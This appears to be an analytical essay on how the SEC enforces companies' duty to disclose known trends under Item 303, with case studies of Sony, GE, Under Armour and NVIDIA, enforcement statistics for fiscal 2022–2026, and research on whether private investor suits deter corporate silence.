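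The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so the SEC can argue for a higher count, and companies that settle often agree to pay more than counting each document as one violation would justify. Sony paid $1 million in 1998, although the SEC had charged it only with reporting violations in four documents. The maximum at the lowest tier, with each document counted once, would have been $200,000 under the original 1990 amounts. Sony presumably agreed to more because a trial would have been costly and the SEC might have persuaded a court to use a higher tier.

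Since 2006, the commissioners have set the amount of a penalty by considering whether the company benefited from the violation and whether a penalty would further hurt shareholders who had already lost money. They also give credit for cooperation. Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* (2026) describes a drug developer that raised $40 million from investors without telling them that regulators had halted trials of its two cancer drugs two weeks earlier. The developer paid no penalty because it reported itself and cooperated. In the same month, December 2024, a medical device maker agreed to pay $175 million for misleading investors about the risks of one device, although none of the SEC's charges required intent.

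### Four cases about known trends

#### Sony

In 1989 Sony bought Columbia Pictures and a smaller production company for $3.6 billion. The film business lost money every year, for a total of about $967 million by March 1994. Investors could not see these losses because Sony reported the films and its profitable music business as a single "entertainment" segment, although its outside auditors and American finance officers preferred to report them separately.

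Sony's annual report for that year mentioned box office share and Academy Award nominations, and acknowledged that some films had disappointed. It left out the film unit's $448 million net loss for the year. In November 1994 Sony wrote off $2.7 billion of what it had paid for the studios, and its shares fell 5 to 6 percent.

The SEC identified the "known trend" as the losses of more than $1 billion that Sony had accumulated by June 1994. It also criticised Sony for not disclosing that it had been considering a large write-off for more than a year. Both findings concerned facts that managers already had, so the SEC did not have to second-guess a forecast. The SEC (1998) obtained the $1 million penalty through a federal court, and Sony agreed to have an independent auditor examine its next MD&A and to make its chief financial officer responsible for its disclosures. The penalty equalled the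 largest the SEC had imposed for a disclosure violation. Investors who had made similar allegations settled with Sony for $12.5 million in June 1997, more than a year before the SEC finished.

#### General Electric

General Electric (GE) agreed in December 2020 to pay a $200 million penalty for disclosure violations involving its power and insurance businesses. According to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020), reductions in earlier cost estimates had produced a quarter of the power unit's profits in 2016 and nearly half in the first nine months of 2017. GE reported the profits without explaining this. It also increased its cash collections by selling customers' future payments to its own finance arm, which left less to collect in later years.

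The insurance business had the clearest known trend. GE had promised to pay for the long-term care of elderly policyholders, and their claims had exceeded its projections for years. The SEC found that, despite "known continuing trends of increasing costs", GE lowered its estimate of claims in the distant future and concluded that it had no losses to record. It later took a charge of $9.5 billion before tax. GE's shares lost almost 75 percent of their value as the bad news about both businesses came out in 2017 and 2018.

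The SEC charged GE with negligent fraud and with breaking reporting and accounting rules, according to SEC Actions' *GE Settles SEC Accounting/Disclosure Issues, Paying $200 Million*. GE also had to report to the agency on its controls for a year, but the SEC agreed to keep those reports private, so investors could not judge whether the controls had improved.

GE's investors recovered $362.5 million in a suit they filed in 2017. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters describes the suit as being about the power unit's sales of future revenue for cash, so the insurance trend seems to have been left mainly to the SEC. The investors' lawyers estimated the recoverable damages at $1 billion to $4.5 billion, according to ISS (2025), which advises institutional shareholders. On that estimate, investors recovered 8 to 36 percent of their losses, before nearly $70 million in legal fees (Bloomberg Law, *GE $363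 Million Investor Class Settlement Gets Final Court Nod*, 2025).

#### Under Armour

The sportswear company Under Armour had reported revenue growth of more than 20 percent for 26 quarters in a row. In late 2015 its managers saw that sales would fall short of analysts' forecasts, so they asked customers to take early delivery of goods ordered for the following quarter, sometimes offering discounts or more time to pay. The company moved $408 million of sales forward this way over six quarters, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Under Armour, Inc* (2021).

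If a company moves $100 of sales from January to December, it has to find another $100 of sales in January. The following December, it also has to grow from a base that is $100 too high. Under Armour's staff called this a "double impact on the growth rate", and the company had to pull forward more and more sales. It moved $45 million in the third quarter of 2015 and $172 million in the last quarter of 2016, about 13 percent of that quarter's revenue. In January 2017 it still reported growth of only 12 percent, and its shares fell 23 percent.

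The sales were real, and the SEC did not find that Under Armour had recorded them wrongly. It objected under Item 303 that managers knew the practice was reasonably likely to reduce future revenue and did not disclose this, while they attributed the growth to new products and the strength of the brand. The SEC official in charge of the case said the company had concealed "known uncertainties." Under Armour paid $9 million in May 2021. Investors who had sued over the same quarters settled for $434 million in June 2024, shortly before the trial, about 48 times the SEC's penalty.

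#### NVIDIA

In 2017, cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of the graphics chips NVIDIA designed for video games. The price of one cryptocurrency, Ether, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 that year. NVIDIA's gaming revenue grew 52 percent year over year in one quarter and 25 percent in the next. Its sales staff, especially in China, told the company that cryptocurrency was behind much of the demand.

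NVIDIA could not tell which buyers were gamers, but its employees' estimates indicated that cryptocurrency was a significant factor in the growth. In *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), the SEC treated those estimates as enough to require disclosure. NVIDIA could have described the factor without giving an exact figure.

NVIDIA's quarterly reports mentioned cryptocurrency only in connection with a separate line of chips for large producers, so a reader could easily have concluded that the gaming business did not depend on cryptocurrency. The company corrected this in its annual report of February 2018.

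NVIDIA paid $5.5 million, about five hours of its sales in fiscal 2018. The SEC relied on Item 303's clause about quarterly reports, which requires companies to discuss material changes in results from the same quarter a year earlier, rather than its "known trends" clause. It therefore had to show only that NVIDIA had not properly explained growth that had already happened, not what managers expected cryptocurrency prices to do. The case still concerns a risk to future revenue, which was why investors kept asking, but it is weaker evidence of how the SEC would enforce the duty to report a trend that has not yet shown up in the accounts.

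NVIDIA's investors sued too. The Ninth Circuit allowed their case to proceed in 2023, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal without deciding it.

### How often the SEC has acted

The SEC sorts its cases into broad categories, such as reporting by listed companies, and does not publish how many involve Item 303. About a dozen prominent cases concern known trends or uncertainties, starting with Caterpillar in 1992 and including Coca-Cola in 2005 and Bank of America in 2014. Seven came between 2018 and 2022, including those against the theme park company SeaWorld, the chip maker Marvell, the drinks company Diageo and the printer maker HP. In November 2024 an animal health company paid $15 million after offering distributors incentives to buy more than their customers needed. The true total is certainly higher, because small settlements attract little attention,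 but it would have to be many times higher to suggest that the SEC polices Item 303 routinely.

The dates partly support Partida's complaint that enforcement is inconsistent, though other commentators have called it "vigorous". A company that omitted a known trend in 2000 had much less to fear from the SEC than one that did so in 2016. But the cluster of later cases weakens his suggestion that the SEC acts only on blatant violations. NVIDIA's conduct, for example, was hardly blatant, and the company corrected it within months.

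*Another MD&A Known Trend Disclosure and Materiality Lesson*, from the legal training organisation PLI, says that these cases almost never involve errors in the accounts. In a typical case, the documentary *Blackfish*, about SeaWorld's captive killer whales, hurt the company's business, and its shares fell 33 percent on the day it admitted a problem.

| Company | What it left out | SEC penalty | Investors' suit |
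|---|---|---|---|
| Sony (1998) | Losses of more than $1 billion on films | $1 million | Settled for $12.5 million |
| SeaWorld (2018) | The effect of a critical documentary | $4 million | Settled for $65 million |
| General Electric (2020) | Rising insurance costs; the sources of profit and cash in its power unit | $200 million | Settled for $362.5 million |
| Under Armour (2021) | Sales moved forward from later quarters | $9 million | Settled for $434 million |
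| NVIDIA (2022) | Cryptocurrency demand for gaming chips | $5.5 million | Allowed to proceed |

In every case that has settled, investors recovered more than the SEC imposed. But a settlement compensates shareholders for losses, while the penalties that Under Armour and NVIDIA paid went to the Treasury. The SEC also made each company promise not to use its penalty to reduce any damages it might owe investors.

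The table includes no pure omission. All five companies said something reassuring while leaving out the bad news, so investors could argue that they had told half-truths. Four of the cases also followed a fall in the share price when the news came out. The exception was NVIDIA, whose investors sued after a later fall. The SEC clearly has the legal power to punish complete silence, but in these cases it acted mostly where investors could also sue. *Macquarie* leaves the SEC alone to pursue a different kind of case, in which the company has said nothing and perhaps nobody outside it has noticed.

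### Fewer cases under Atkins

The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which mostly bar people from the industry after a court has ruled against them. The other 235 were stand-alone cases, which are the better measure of new investigations.

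| Fiscal year | All actions | Stand-alone actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 760 | 462 |
| 2023 | 784 | 501 |
| 2024 | 583 | 431 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 |

Public companies and their subsidiaries were defendants in 16 of the stand-alone cases (under 7 percent), down from 56 a year earlier. The previous low since records began in fiscal 2010 was 37. Eight of the 16 cases involved allegations about companies' reporting and disclosure, in a market with roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies.

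Some of the decline came before the change of administration. Total actions fell by a quarter in fiscal 2024, when Democrats still controlled the commission. Jones Day notes that enforcement often dips when an administration changes because staff have to adjust to new priorities. But that explains a weak first year better than a weak second one, and fiscal 2026 was weaker than the year of the change.

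#### The SEC's explanation

Atkins rejects the number of cases as a measure of success. He argued in October 2025 that rewarding SEC staff only for bringing cases discourages them from recommending that the agency drop weak ones. David Woodcock, the director of enforcement, said similarly a year later that "activity and effectiveness are not the same". They can cite one measure that improved. The SEC returned about $731 million to harmed investors in fiscal 2026, 2.8 times as much as the year before.

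The argument about incentives is reasonable, and raw totals can mislead. Of the 348 cases, 66 were against companies that had simply failed to file reports on time. But the SEC has made the claim of better quality hard to check. Legal 500 notes that the agency reported in 2025 how many investigations it had closed without charges, but gave no comparable figure for 2026.

Critics say the SEC is retreating. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a political opponent of the administration who is likely to lead the Senate Banking Committee in 2027, has promised to examine whether the SEC under Atkins protects the public or works "for scammers". Fewer cases do not prove that more companies are breaking the rules, but the critics have a stronger argument that the agency has given up much of its capacity to detect violations.

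#### Staff and money

Departures between October 2024 and May 2025 cut the SEC's headcount by about 15 percent, to roughly 4,200. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the agency requested funding for 1,178 people in the Division of Enforcement, down from 1,424 two years earlier, according to Gibson Dunn. The total budget stayed flat at about $2.1 billion. The division's director also left after six months. Woodcock says he is now "comfortable" with staffing, and the SEC has started to hire again. It has also set up a financial reporting and accounting unit, which might in time bring more cases about MD&A.

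#### Cases without intent

For known trends, which cases the SEC brings may matter more than how many. Jones Day counted 19 SEC cases about companies' accounts and disclosures in fiscal 2025 before the new administration took office and seven afterwards. The SEC alleged deliberate deception in all seven. The firm expects the SEC to lose interest in "unintentionally imperfect disclosures" and to use negligence charges mainly as a compromise when its evidence of intent is uncertain.

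If the SEC now pursues only companies that meant to deceive, it gives up its main legal advantage over private investors, and a company that carelessly omits a known trend faces little legal risk. No rule has changed, and a new chair could reverse the policy, but the five-year limit would start to bar cases from the intervening years.

Companies that do face charges are also paying less. Public companies and subsidiaries agreed to pay a total of $184 million in fiscal 2026, down more than $600 million from the year before. Only 63 percent of those that settled paid anything, compared with an average of 92 percent from 2017 to 2025. Atkins has long argued that penalties on companies hurt the shareholders the SEC is supposed to protect and do little to deter managers.

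The agency has also abandoned some pending cases. In November 2025 it dropped its suit against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, although a judge had let one of the fraud claims go forward. The SEC had initially accused the company of, among other things, describing its cyber risks too generally. Jones Day thinks the agency is unlikely to try such a theory again soon.

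### New York's case against ExxonMobil

State officials can act when the SEC does not. The strongest state law is New York's Martin Act of 1921, which prohibits concealment as well as false statements in the sale of securities. The state's attorney general does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on what it said. The state's highest court held in 1987 that investors cannot sue under the act, so only the state can enforce it.

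In October 2018, after an investigation of about three years, the attorney general sued ExxonMobil. The company had told investors that it planned for governments to make carbon emissions more expensive by using a "proxy cost" that would reach about $80 a ton in developed countries by 2040. The state alleged that Exxon often used lower figures, or none, when it assessed particular projects, so investors thought the company was better prepared for climate regulation than it was. An expert for the state estimated the harm to shareholders at between $476 million and $1.6 billion.

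Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and ruled for Exxon in December 2019. He accepted that the company used the proxy cost to forecast world demand for oil and gas, and the lower figures to estimate what a particular project's emissions might cost. The state therefore had not shown that Exxon's description of its planning was false.

The state had not shown that the difference mattered to investors either. No investor testified to having been misled, and the judge did not believe the expert's account of how the disclosures had affected the share price. He concluded that a long-range assumption about carbon costs in 2040 was unlikely to have changed a reasonable investor's decision to buy Exxon's shares. On the last day of the trial, the state had dropped its two other fraud claims, which would have required it to prove that investors had relied on Exxon's statements.

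The case was harder to win than a typical one under Item 303. Exxon had discussed the risk publicly, so the state had to prove that the company's description was misleading, while the SEC can win by showing that a required discussion is missing. But both kinds of case require proof of materiality. The attorney general had millions of pages of documents and did not need to prove intent, but still lost because the distant cost of climate regulation did not seem important enough to shareholders. Ostrager wrote that he was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for its contribution to climate change, because the case was about securities fraud.

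## Whether enforcement by a regulator alone deters silence

The SEC can deter managers from hiding known trends without catching every company that does so, as long as managers expect that hiding a trend will cost more than it saves. Anyone who relies on the SEC alone to do this has to believe that it catches enough omissions, that its penalties are large enough, that it will keep bringing these cases when its leaders change, and that private investors' suits would add little or do harm.

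### What silence saves and what it costs

The expected sanction is the penalty for a violation multiplied by the probability that the SEC detects and punishes it:

expected sanction = probability × penalty

Silence is unprofitable when the expected sanction exceeds the gain from it. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the break-even rate, the probability of a penalty at which the expected sanction equals the gain.

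Suppose the mining company borrows $1 billion from its banks for a year while its managers keep quiet about the dam. If the banks had known, they would have charged one percentage point more, so silence saves the company $10 million. If the company expected a penalty of $200 million, the amount General Electric paid, the SEC would have to punish only one such omission in 20 to cancel out that saving. If it expected to pay $15 million, as the animal health company did when it settled in November 2024, the SEC would have to punish two in three.

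The last two rows of the table add private suits to the calculation, assuming that every omission the SEC punishes also brings a suit with a 46 percent chance of settling. That rate comes from *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings and colleagues, 2021), which covers 654 suits that investors filed over earnings news between 2001 and 2015. The 301 settlements had a median of $9.5 million and a mean of $68.1 million.

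| What the company faces if caught | Average cost | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $200 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Penalty of $15 million | $15 million | 67% |
| Penalty of $15 million, and a 46% chance of a $9.5 million settlement | $19.4 million | 52% |
| Penalty of $15 million, and a 46% chance of a $68.1 million settlement | $46.3 million | 22% |

A few enormous settlements raise the mean, so the third row is closer to the usual experience. But managers who fear an enormous settlement have reason to go by the fourth row.

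A penalty smaller than the company's gain cannot deter at any detection rate. Under Armour's $9 million penalty is less than the mining company's $10 million gain, and so is the $4.7 million that a court could impose for four reckless reports if it counted each as one violation. A court can instead set the penalty equal to the gain, but a $10 million penalty would work only if the SEC caught every violator. If the court also made the company hand over the gain, the total would be $20 million and the break-even detection rate would be 50 percent.

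The probability in the formula is the product of the chances of detection, pursuit and payment. If someone notices 30 percent of omissions, the SEC pursues half of those, and, as in fiscal 2026, 63 percent of the companies it pursues pay anything, the chance of a penalty is about 9 percent. At these hypothetical odds, a $200 million penalty would still deter the mining company, with an expected sanction of about $19 million. A $15 million penalty would have an expected sanction of $1.4 million.

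A company that the SEC catches also loses some of its reputation. *What Makes the Bonding Stick* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2017) reviews research showing that share prices fall by more than legal costs can explain when a financial reporting violation comes to light. Action by the SEC or its British counterpart seems to be pivotal in triggering the loss. If the mining company lost $85 million in this way on top of a $15 million penalty, the break-even rate would drop from 67 to 10 percent. This helps the case for a regulator acting alone, because the loss adds to a modest penalty at no cost to the agency. But part of any fall in the share price would reflect the weakness of the dam, and only the part due to lost trust would punish the silence.

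The formula also treats the company as a single person who weighs gains against losses. In practice, a chief executive might keep a $2 million bonus by hiding the trend, while the shareholders pay the penalty after she has left. Fining her would solve that problem if she could pay. Spindler (2019), in *Optimal Deterrence When Shareholders Desire Fraud*, concludes that the right fine is about the same size whether the company or the manager is liable, but that managers' inability to pay may be a reason to fine the company. Shareholders are not always innocent, since those who plan to sell soon gain when silence inflates the share price.

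### Why the number of cases is not a detection rate

In fiscal 2026 the SEC brought eight cases about the reporting and disclosure of public companies, in a market with roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies, a ratio of 0.17 percent. If that ratio were the right probability to use in the formula, the mining company's expected sanction would be only $340,000, even with a $200 million penalty.

But a detection rate is the share of violations that are punished, and most listed companies presumably have not hidden a known trend. With eight cases, the SEC would have caught 80 percent of violators if there were 10 and 1 percent if there were 800. Nobody knows how many there are, because an omission is not visible in the filing.

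The numerator is also hard to interpret, because cases that the SEC settles in one year usually concern reports from several years earlier, and the eight were not all about known trends. A year with few cases could mean that deterrence is working and companies are disclosing what they should, or that the regulator has stopped looking. The fall from 56 cases against public companies and their subsidiaries to 16 is therefore better evidence of the SEC's effort than of its success in deterring silence.

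Deterrence depends on how likely a company's managers think enforcement is, and their estimate may be far from the truth. Managers who remember the cluster of Item 303 cases between 2018 and 2022 may overestimate the risk for years. Once they notice that the cases have stopped, the SEC can't easily restore their earlier estimate with a press release.

### Whether the SEC's priorities stay the same

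The SEC has changed its attitude to penalties more than once. In September 2013 Mary Jo White, then its new chair, said the agency had to make "aggressive use" of its power to impose them. Her co-director of enforcement added that penalties were a language any defendant would understand, according to *SEC "Monetary Penalties Speak Very Loudly," But What Do They Say*. Atkins holds nearly the opposite view of penalties on companies.

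The five-year limit on penalties reduces the effect of such changes. If the mining company leaves the dam out of an annual report in March 2027, the SEC can seek a penalty until March 2032, more than three years after the next president takes office. A cautious manager would therefore have to guess what a later commission will do. But that commission would have to reconstruct what managers knew years earlier, perhaps without the staff who would have followed up the first tip. The risk of a later penalty may also matter little to a manager who expects to retire in 2029.

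Instability does more damage to a duty that only one body enforces, because nobody else can act when that body loses interest.

### The case for leaving enforcement to the SEC

Amanda Rose, a law professor, has argued at length for relying less on private suits. In *Reforming Securities Litigation Reform* (2008), she asked whether private enforcement of Rule 10b-5 is worth keeping. She began from an academic consensus that compensation cannot justify the typical class action, which leaves deterrence as its main defence.

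The company usually pays the compensation, so its shareholders bear the cost. Suppose the mining company pays $100 million to people who bought its shares during two years of silence. The payment reduces the company's value by about $100 million, so buyers who still hold their shares pay for part of their own compensation. A pension fund that buys and sells thousands of shares will overpay because of some deceptions and profit from others. Over time these gains and losses largely offset each other, and the fund is left mostly paying lawyers. Licht and colleagues cite research suggesting that lawyers receive about half of the direct costs that companies pay, while liability insurance protects managers from paying almost anything themselves. The British government has cited the circular payments and the cost in questioning whether investors should have a right to sue companies for securities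 fraud at all.

Deterrence matters more on this view, because hidden bad news hurts more people than the shareholders who lost money. Rose (2017), in *Designing an Efficient Securities-Fraud Deterrence Regime*, explains that investors who don't trust companies' disclosures pay less for all securities, which makes it more expensive for honest companies to raise money. But private suits might deter the wrong things. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages choose cases for their likely payout, which depends on how many shares changed hands and how far the price fell, not on how badly the managers behaved. A company that made a defensible judgement about a trend may still settle to avoid the risk of a trial. If many do, managers start writing disclosures to guard against lawsuits, and the risk-factor sections get longer. A public agency can decline a technically sound case that would do no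 good.

In 2010, Rose extended the question to all enforcers, including class action plaintiffs, the SEC and state regulators, in *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence*. She thought that using multiple enforcers could work best under certain conditions, but found it unclear at best whether those conditions exist in the United States. She also doubted that more data would settle the matter. The law professors William Bratton and Michael Wachter went further and proposed abolishing the usual Rule 10b-5 class action, and Rose supported them in *Fraud on the Market*.

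Some evidence suggests that suits make companies wary of speaking. Among companies sued by investors, those that had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in the case, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015). Plaintiffs' lawyers also use disclosures to choose whom to sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (2018) reports an estimate that requiring every company to reveal what it pays for managers' liability insurance would add weak suits equal to 12 to 19 percent of all securities class actions.

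Bratton and Wachter, however, proposed replacing private suits with more public enforcement against the individuals responsible. *Macquarie* removed some private suits, but the SEC got no additional money or staff to compensate. Bratton and Wachter's argument therefore gives little support to removing private enforcement while the regulator shrinks.

### The case for private suits

A private law firm that expects a share of a settlement can spend millions of dollars of its own money on documents and experts without asking Congress for a budget, and the number of such firms can grow when there is more fraud to pursue. The SEC's Division of Enforcement, by contrast, has about 1,200 people to cover companies' failures to disclose trends along with insider trading, investment advisers, crypto fraud and everything else the agency polices.

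Investors' lawyers are also independent of the government. They have their own reasons to sue or to settle cheaply, but an election doesn't change those reasons. Hutton and colleagues linked political donations to comment letters, which is one reason to want that independence. Licht and colleagues cite earlier research that found the SEC was relatively lenient towards foreign companies. Neither finding proves that politics or diplomacy decides individual cases, but a second enforcer would matter less if the regulator had no such tendencies.

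When the SEC charges a company, investors often sue over the same conduct, an effect Platt (2020) calls "piggybacking." Platt notes that the SEC denies taking this effect into account when it makes enforcement policy. Because of these private suits, an SEC charge over a half-truth can lead to a total sanction larger than the SEC's own penalty. A company that has said nothing about a known trend no longer faces such suits, so the SEC would have to raise its own penalties to keep the total the same.

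In *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* (2016), Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard compared violations that only the SEC had pursued with violations that only private plaintiffs had pursued. After a violation became public, the private cases showed stronger signs that investors feared insiders knew more than they did, and top officers in those cases were more likely to resign. Choi and Pritchard concluded that their results were consistent with private plaintiffs targeting disclosure violations more precisely than the SEC.

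That finding counts against the claim that a public agency picks better cases, but the comparison is tilted toward private suits in one respect. Private plaintiffs usually wait for a fall in the share price, so their cases tend to involve news that shocked the market. The SEC also pursues violations that cost investors little, as it should when it enforces a reporting rule. The study does not show whether the SEC or private plaintiffs would be better at finding a trend that is still hidden, though private plaintiffs probably find very few.

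### What happened when investors lost the right to sue

In theory, investor suits could lead companies to disclose more or less. Investors sue over misleading statements, which makes it safer to say less, and over late warnings, which makes it safer to say more. Researchers can better test which effect is stronger by studying court rulings that suddenly make it harder to sue some companies but not others. Comparing companies that face many suits with companies that face few cannot show this, because what a company discloses also affects whether investors sue it.

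#### The Morrison ruling

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors in shares traded in Australia accused an Australian bank of a fraud that had begun in its Florida subsidiary. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned about 40 years of lower-court practice by holding that the antifraud provision behind Rule 10b-5 covers only securities listed on an American exchange or bought in the United States. Foreign companies with shares listed both in New York and at home could no longer face American suits from people who had bought at home. The ruling removed about $7 billion of an estimated $9 billion jury verdict against the French media company Vivendi.

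Congressional negotiators responded within a day, agreeing on the final text of the Dodd-Frank Act on 25 June 2010. The Act gave American courts jurisdiction over fraud cases with foreign elements when the SEC or the Justice Department brings them. American enforcement for shares bought abroad therefore became almost entirely public, although investors might still be able to sue in their own countries.

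Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, asked whether these companies then told investors less. Investors in foreign companies that trade mostly in New York lost little of the protection that lawsuits provide, while investors in those that trade mainly at home lost more. Using such differences between companies and between countries, the researchers found that voluntary disclosure fell for good and bad news alike. Companies with a higher percentage of their shares traded abroad cut back more on forecasts, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

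Licht and colleagues found no evidence that the threat to investors' right to sue lowered share prices. They examined prices on 29 March 2010, when the justices made their hostility to foreign claims plain at oral argument. If investors valued the right to sue, shares of the 676 foreign companies listed in the United States should have fallen. They had usable American prices for 575 of these companies and home prices for 397. The listed companies gained between 0.6 and 1.1 percent compared with similar foreign companies not listed in the United States, though other methods gave smaller gains or no clear change. Companies with more of their market value outside the United States, whose shareholders stood to lose more of their ability to sue, tended to gain more at home.

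The researchers then looked for worse reporting over the following months and years. They found almost no sign that companies adjusted their accounts more to smooth out profits, or that they surprised the market with their earnings or changed auditors more often. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares, which tends to widen when traders suspect that others know more, did not widen. Trading did not move to New York, where buyers kept the right to sue. The SEC did not bring more cases to make up for the lost suits, so stricter public enforcement cannot explain the stability.

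#### Why two careful studies can disagree

The two results are compatible, although Licht and colleagues called the fall in voluntary disclosure "puzzling". A company can stop forecasting its profits without making its audited accounts less accurate. Forecasts are optional, and managers who feel less threatened by lawsuits over late bad news may stop issuing them. Auditors, lenders and the SEC still constrain the accounts.

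Share prices reflect the net effect of the ruling, so a company that expected to save $80 million in legal costs would gain even if worse disclosure cost its investors $30 million. A rise in the price could therefore mean that suits did discourage silence, but that investors thought the suits cost more than they were worth.

The ruling may also have changed less than companies expected. *The Myth of Morrison* (Bartlett, Cain and colleagues, 2019) examined 388 securities suits against foreign companies from 2002 to 2017. Before the ruling, 90 percent of the suits against companies with shares on a foreign exchange involved a company also listed in the United States, and the ruling did not change that percentage significantly. The median settlement rose from $13 million to more than $15 million. Worldwide class actions like Vivendi's had been rare. If the actual threat of suits barely changed,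 it isn't surprising that the quality of companies' accounts barely changed either. Managers who had heard lawyers call *Morrison* a "steamroller" might nonetheless have relaxed, which would explain why voluntary forecasts fell. Bartlett and colleagues could not observe the suits that lawyers never filed because of the ruling, so they may understate its effect.

A third *Morrison* study is more closely related to harm to outsiders. Lijun Lei, Sydney Shu and Wayne Thomas examined voluntary reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and summarised their findings in *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. After *Morrison*, foreign companies listed in the United States became less likely to publish an ESG report than other foreign companies. When they did publish one, it used more optimistic words, and they were less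 likely to pay an outsider to check it. The effects were stronger for companies based in countries where shareholders find it harder to sue.

These results matter because the reports cover some of the harms that financial materiality leaves out. They also suggest that other audiences can partly replace investors, since the ruling had less effect in countries that take ESG duties seriously. But tone is a crude measure, because a positive report may accurately describe a good year.

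#### The Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling

The clearest evidence that lawsuits discourage silence comes from the western United States. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit interpreted the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act more strictly than other courts. Investors there had to plead facts strongly suggesting that a company had been *deliberately* reckless, while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. Joel Houston and three colleagues compared the behaviour of 467 companies in the nine states the court covers with that of 467 matched companies elsewhere, in the four years before and four years after the ruling.

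After a ruling in the Ninth Circuit, class actions fell 50 percent more there than in other circuits, according to the American Accounting Association. Before the ruling, companies in the Ninth Circuit and elsewhere were about equally likely to publish an earnings forecast in a given year. Afterwards, Ninth Circuit companies were about 6 percent less likely to publish one, and three years after the ruling they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 for the others. In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court imposed a more uniform standard, and Ninth Circuit companies became more likely to forecast again. Nevada companies also forecast less after a 2001 change in the state's corporate law lowered the risk of suits.

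The technology crash of 2000 would not explain why forecasts picked up after a court decision in 2007, or why they fell in Nevada. It could help explain the fall in California, which it hit hard, because a company that cannot predict its own sales has a good reason to stop forecasting.

Billings and colleagues note that, in Houston's results, the western companies cut their forecasts of bad news but not of good news. That is what one would expect if lawsuits had been forcing managers to give warnings they would rather withhold. After *Morrison*, by contrast, companies cut both. Of the disclosures these studies measure, a forecast of falling profit is the closest to a known trend under Item 303, though forecasts are voluntary and disclosure of known trends is required.

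The SEC's powers over the western companies stayed the same throughout, but they did not keep the companies issuing warnings. However, the SEC had no rule requiring companies to publish forecasts, so this tests whether private suits encourage openness, not whether the SEC can enforce an existing duty to disclose.

#### Companies that investors had sued

Billings and colleagues compared companies that investors had sued with similar ones that had avoided a suit. Like an earlier study, which had concluded that litigation teaches managers to keep quiet, they found that companies forecast less overall after a suit. But only forecasts of good news became rarer and later, while warnings became more frequent and earlier. Many companies that had never given forecasts began to do so.

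In 43 percent of the suits, investors complained that the company gave no warning at all, so managers who responded by warning sooner were addressing that complaint. The suits lasted nearly three years on average, and 53 percent were dismissed, which suggests that the trouble of a suit affects managers even when the company wins. The researchers excluded suits over accounting fraud, so their evidence is about companies that were slow to disclose bad news, the conduct that matters here.

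Across these studies, fewer suits usually meant fewer voluntary warnings. The effect was modest in the studies that measured it in forecasts, and investors may still have been better off once the cost of the suits is counted.

### Disclosure that works without suits

#### Risk factors and the rule of 2005

Until 2005, most companies that disclosed risk factors in their annual reports did so partly to earn the safe harbor for forecasts. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick*, compared companies at high and low risk of a class action from 1996 to 2010. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more about their risks, changed the text more from year to year and made it easier to read. After the SEC made risk factor disclosure compulsory, the low-risk companies narrowed the gap on all three measures.

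A rule changed the behaviour of companies that had little reason to fear investors, which is encouraging for the SEC. High-risk companies still wrote more, though longer sections are not always better. The SEC could also enforce this rule cheaply, because a missing section is easier to see than an undisclosed trend.

#### Mine-safety records

Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records, such as citations from the federal mine-safety agency. The agency had already published those records on its website. Hans Christensen and three colleagues used this rule in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017) to test whether including already public information in a financial report has any effect.

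One study compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. At the mines covered by the rule, citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent relative to the others. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent, presumably because safer work is slower. The researchers attributed the change to wider awareness of the records rather than stricter inspections.

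The threat of a suit over a missing record can hardly explain the result, since the same information was easy to find online. Investors and managers apparently paid more attention to safety once safety records were reported alongside profits. This is the strongest evidence that a disclosure rule can protect people who own no shares without giving them a right to sue.

The mine-safety evidence supports much less confidence about the duty to disclose known trends. The SEC can check a company's filing against citations written by the mine-safety agency's inspectors, and because those citations record past events, no one has to judge what is reasonably likely. The engineers' report on the weak dam, by contrast, sits in the company's own files and concerns something that has not happened. A regulator working alone can enforce the duty to disclose citations by comparing records, but it needs an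 informant to enforce the duty to disclose known trends.

#### What regulators can spend

A regulator's resources matter. An influential study of securities laws found that rules on disclosure and private liability were associated with stronger financial markets, while regulators' formal powers were not. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe suspected that the study missed the effect of regulators because it counted powers they might never use. In their 2009 paper, *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, they instead measured regulators' staff and budgets relative to the size of the country or its economy.

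In a comparison of countries, those with better-resourced regulators had deeper financial markets. Public enforcement was about as important as disclosure rules in explaining differences in market depth, and more important than the rules on private liability. The comparison cannot prove which came first, since a country with a large stock market has more reason and more money to hire regulators. It also compares whole legal systems, so it does not predict the effect of removing one kind of suit in one country.

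Jackson and Roe's result is often, and rightly, cited in favour of public enforcement. But they found stronger markets where regulators had the resources to enforce, and the SEC has become smaller. Anyone persuaded by their result should worry more about the SEC's shrinking than about *Macquarie*.

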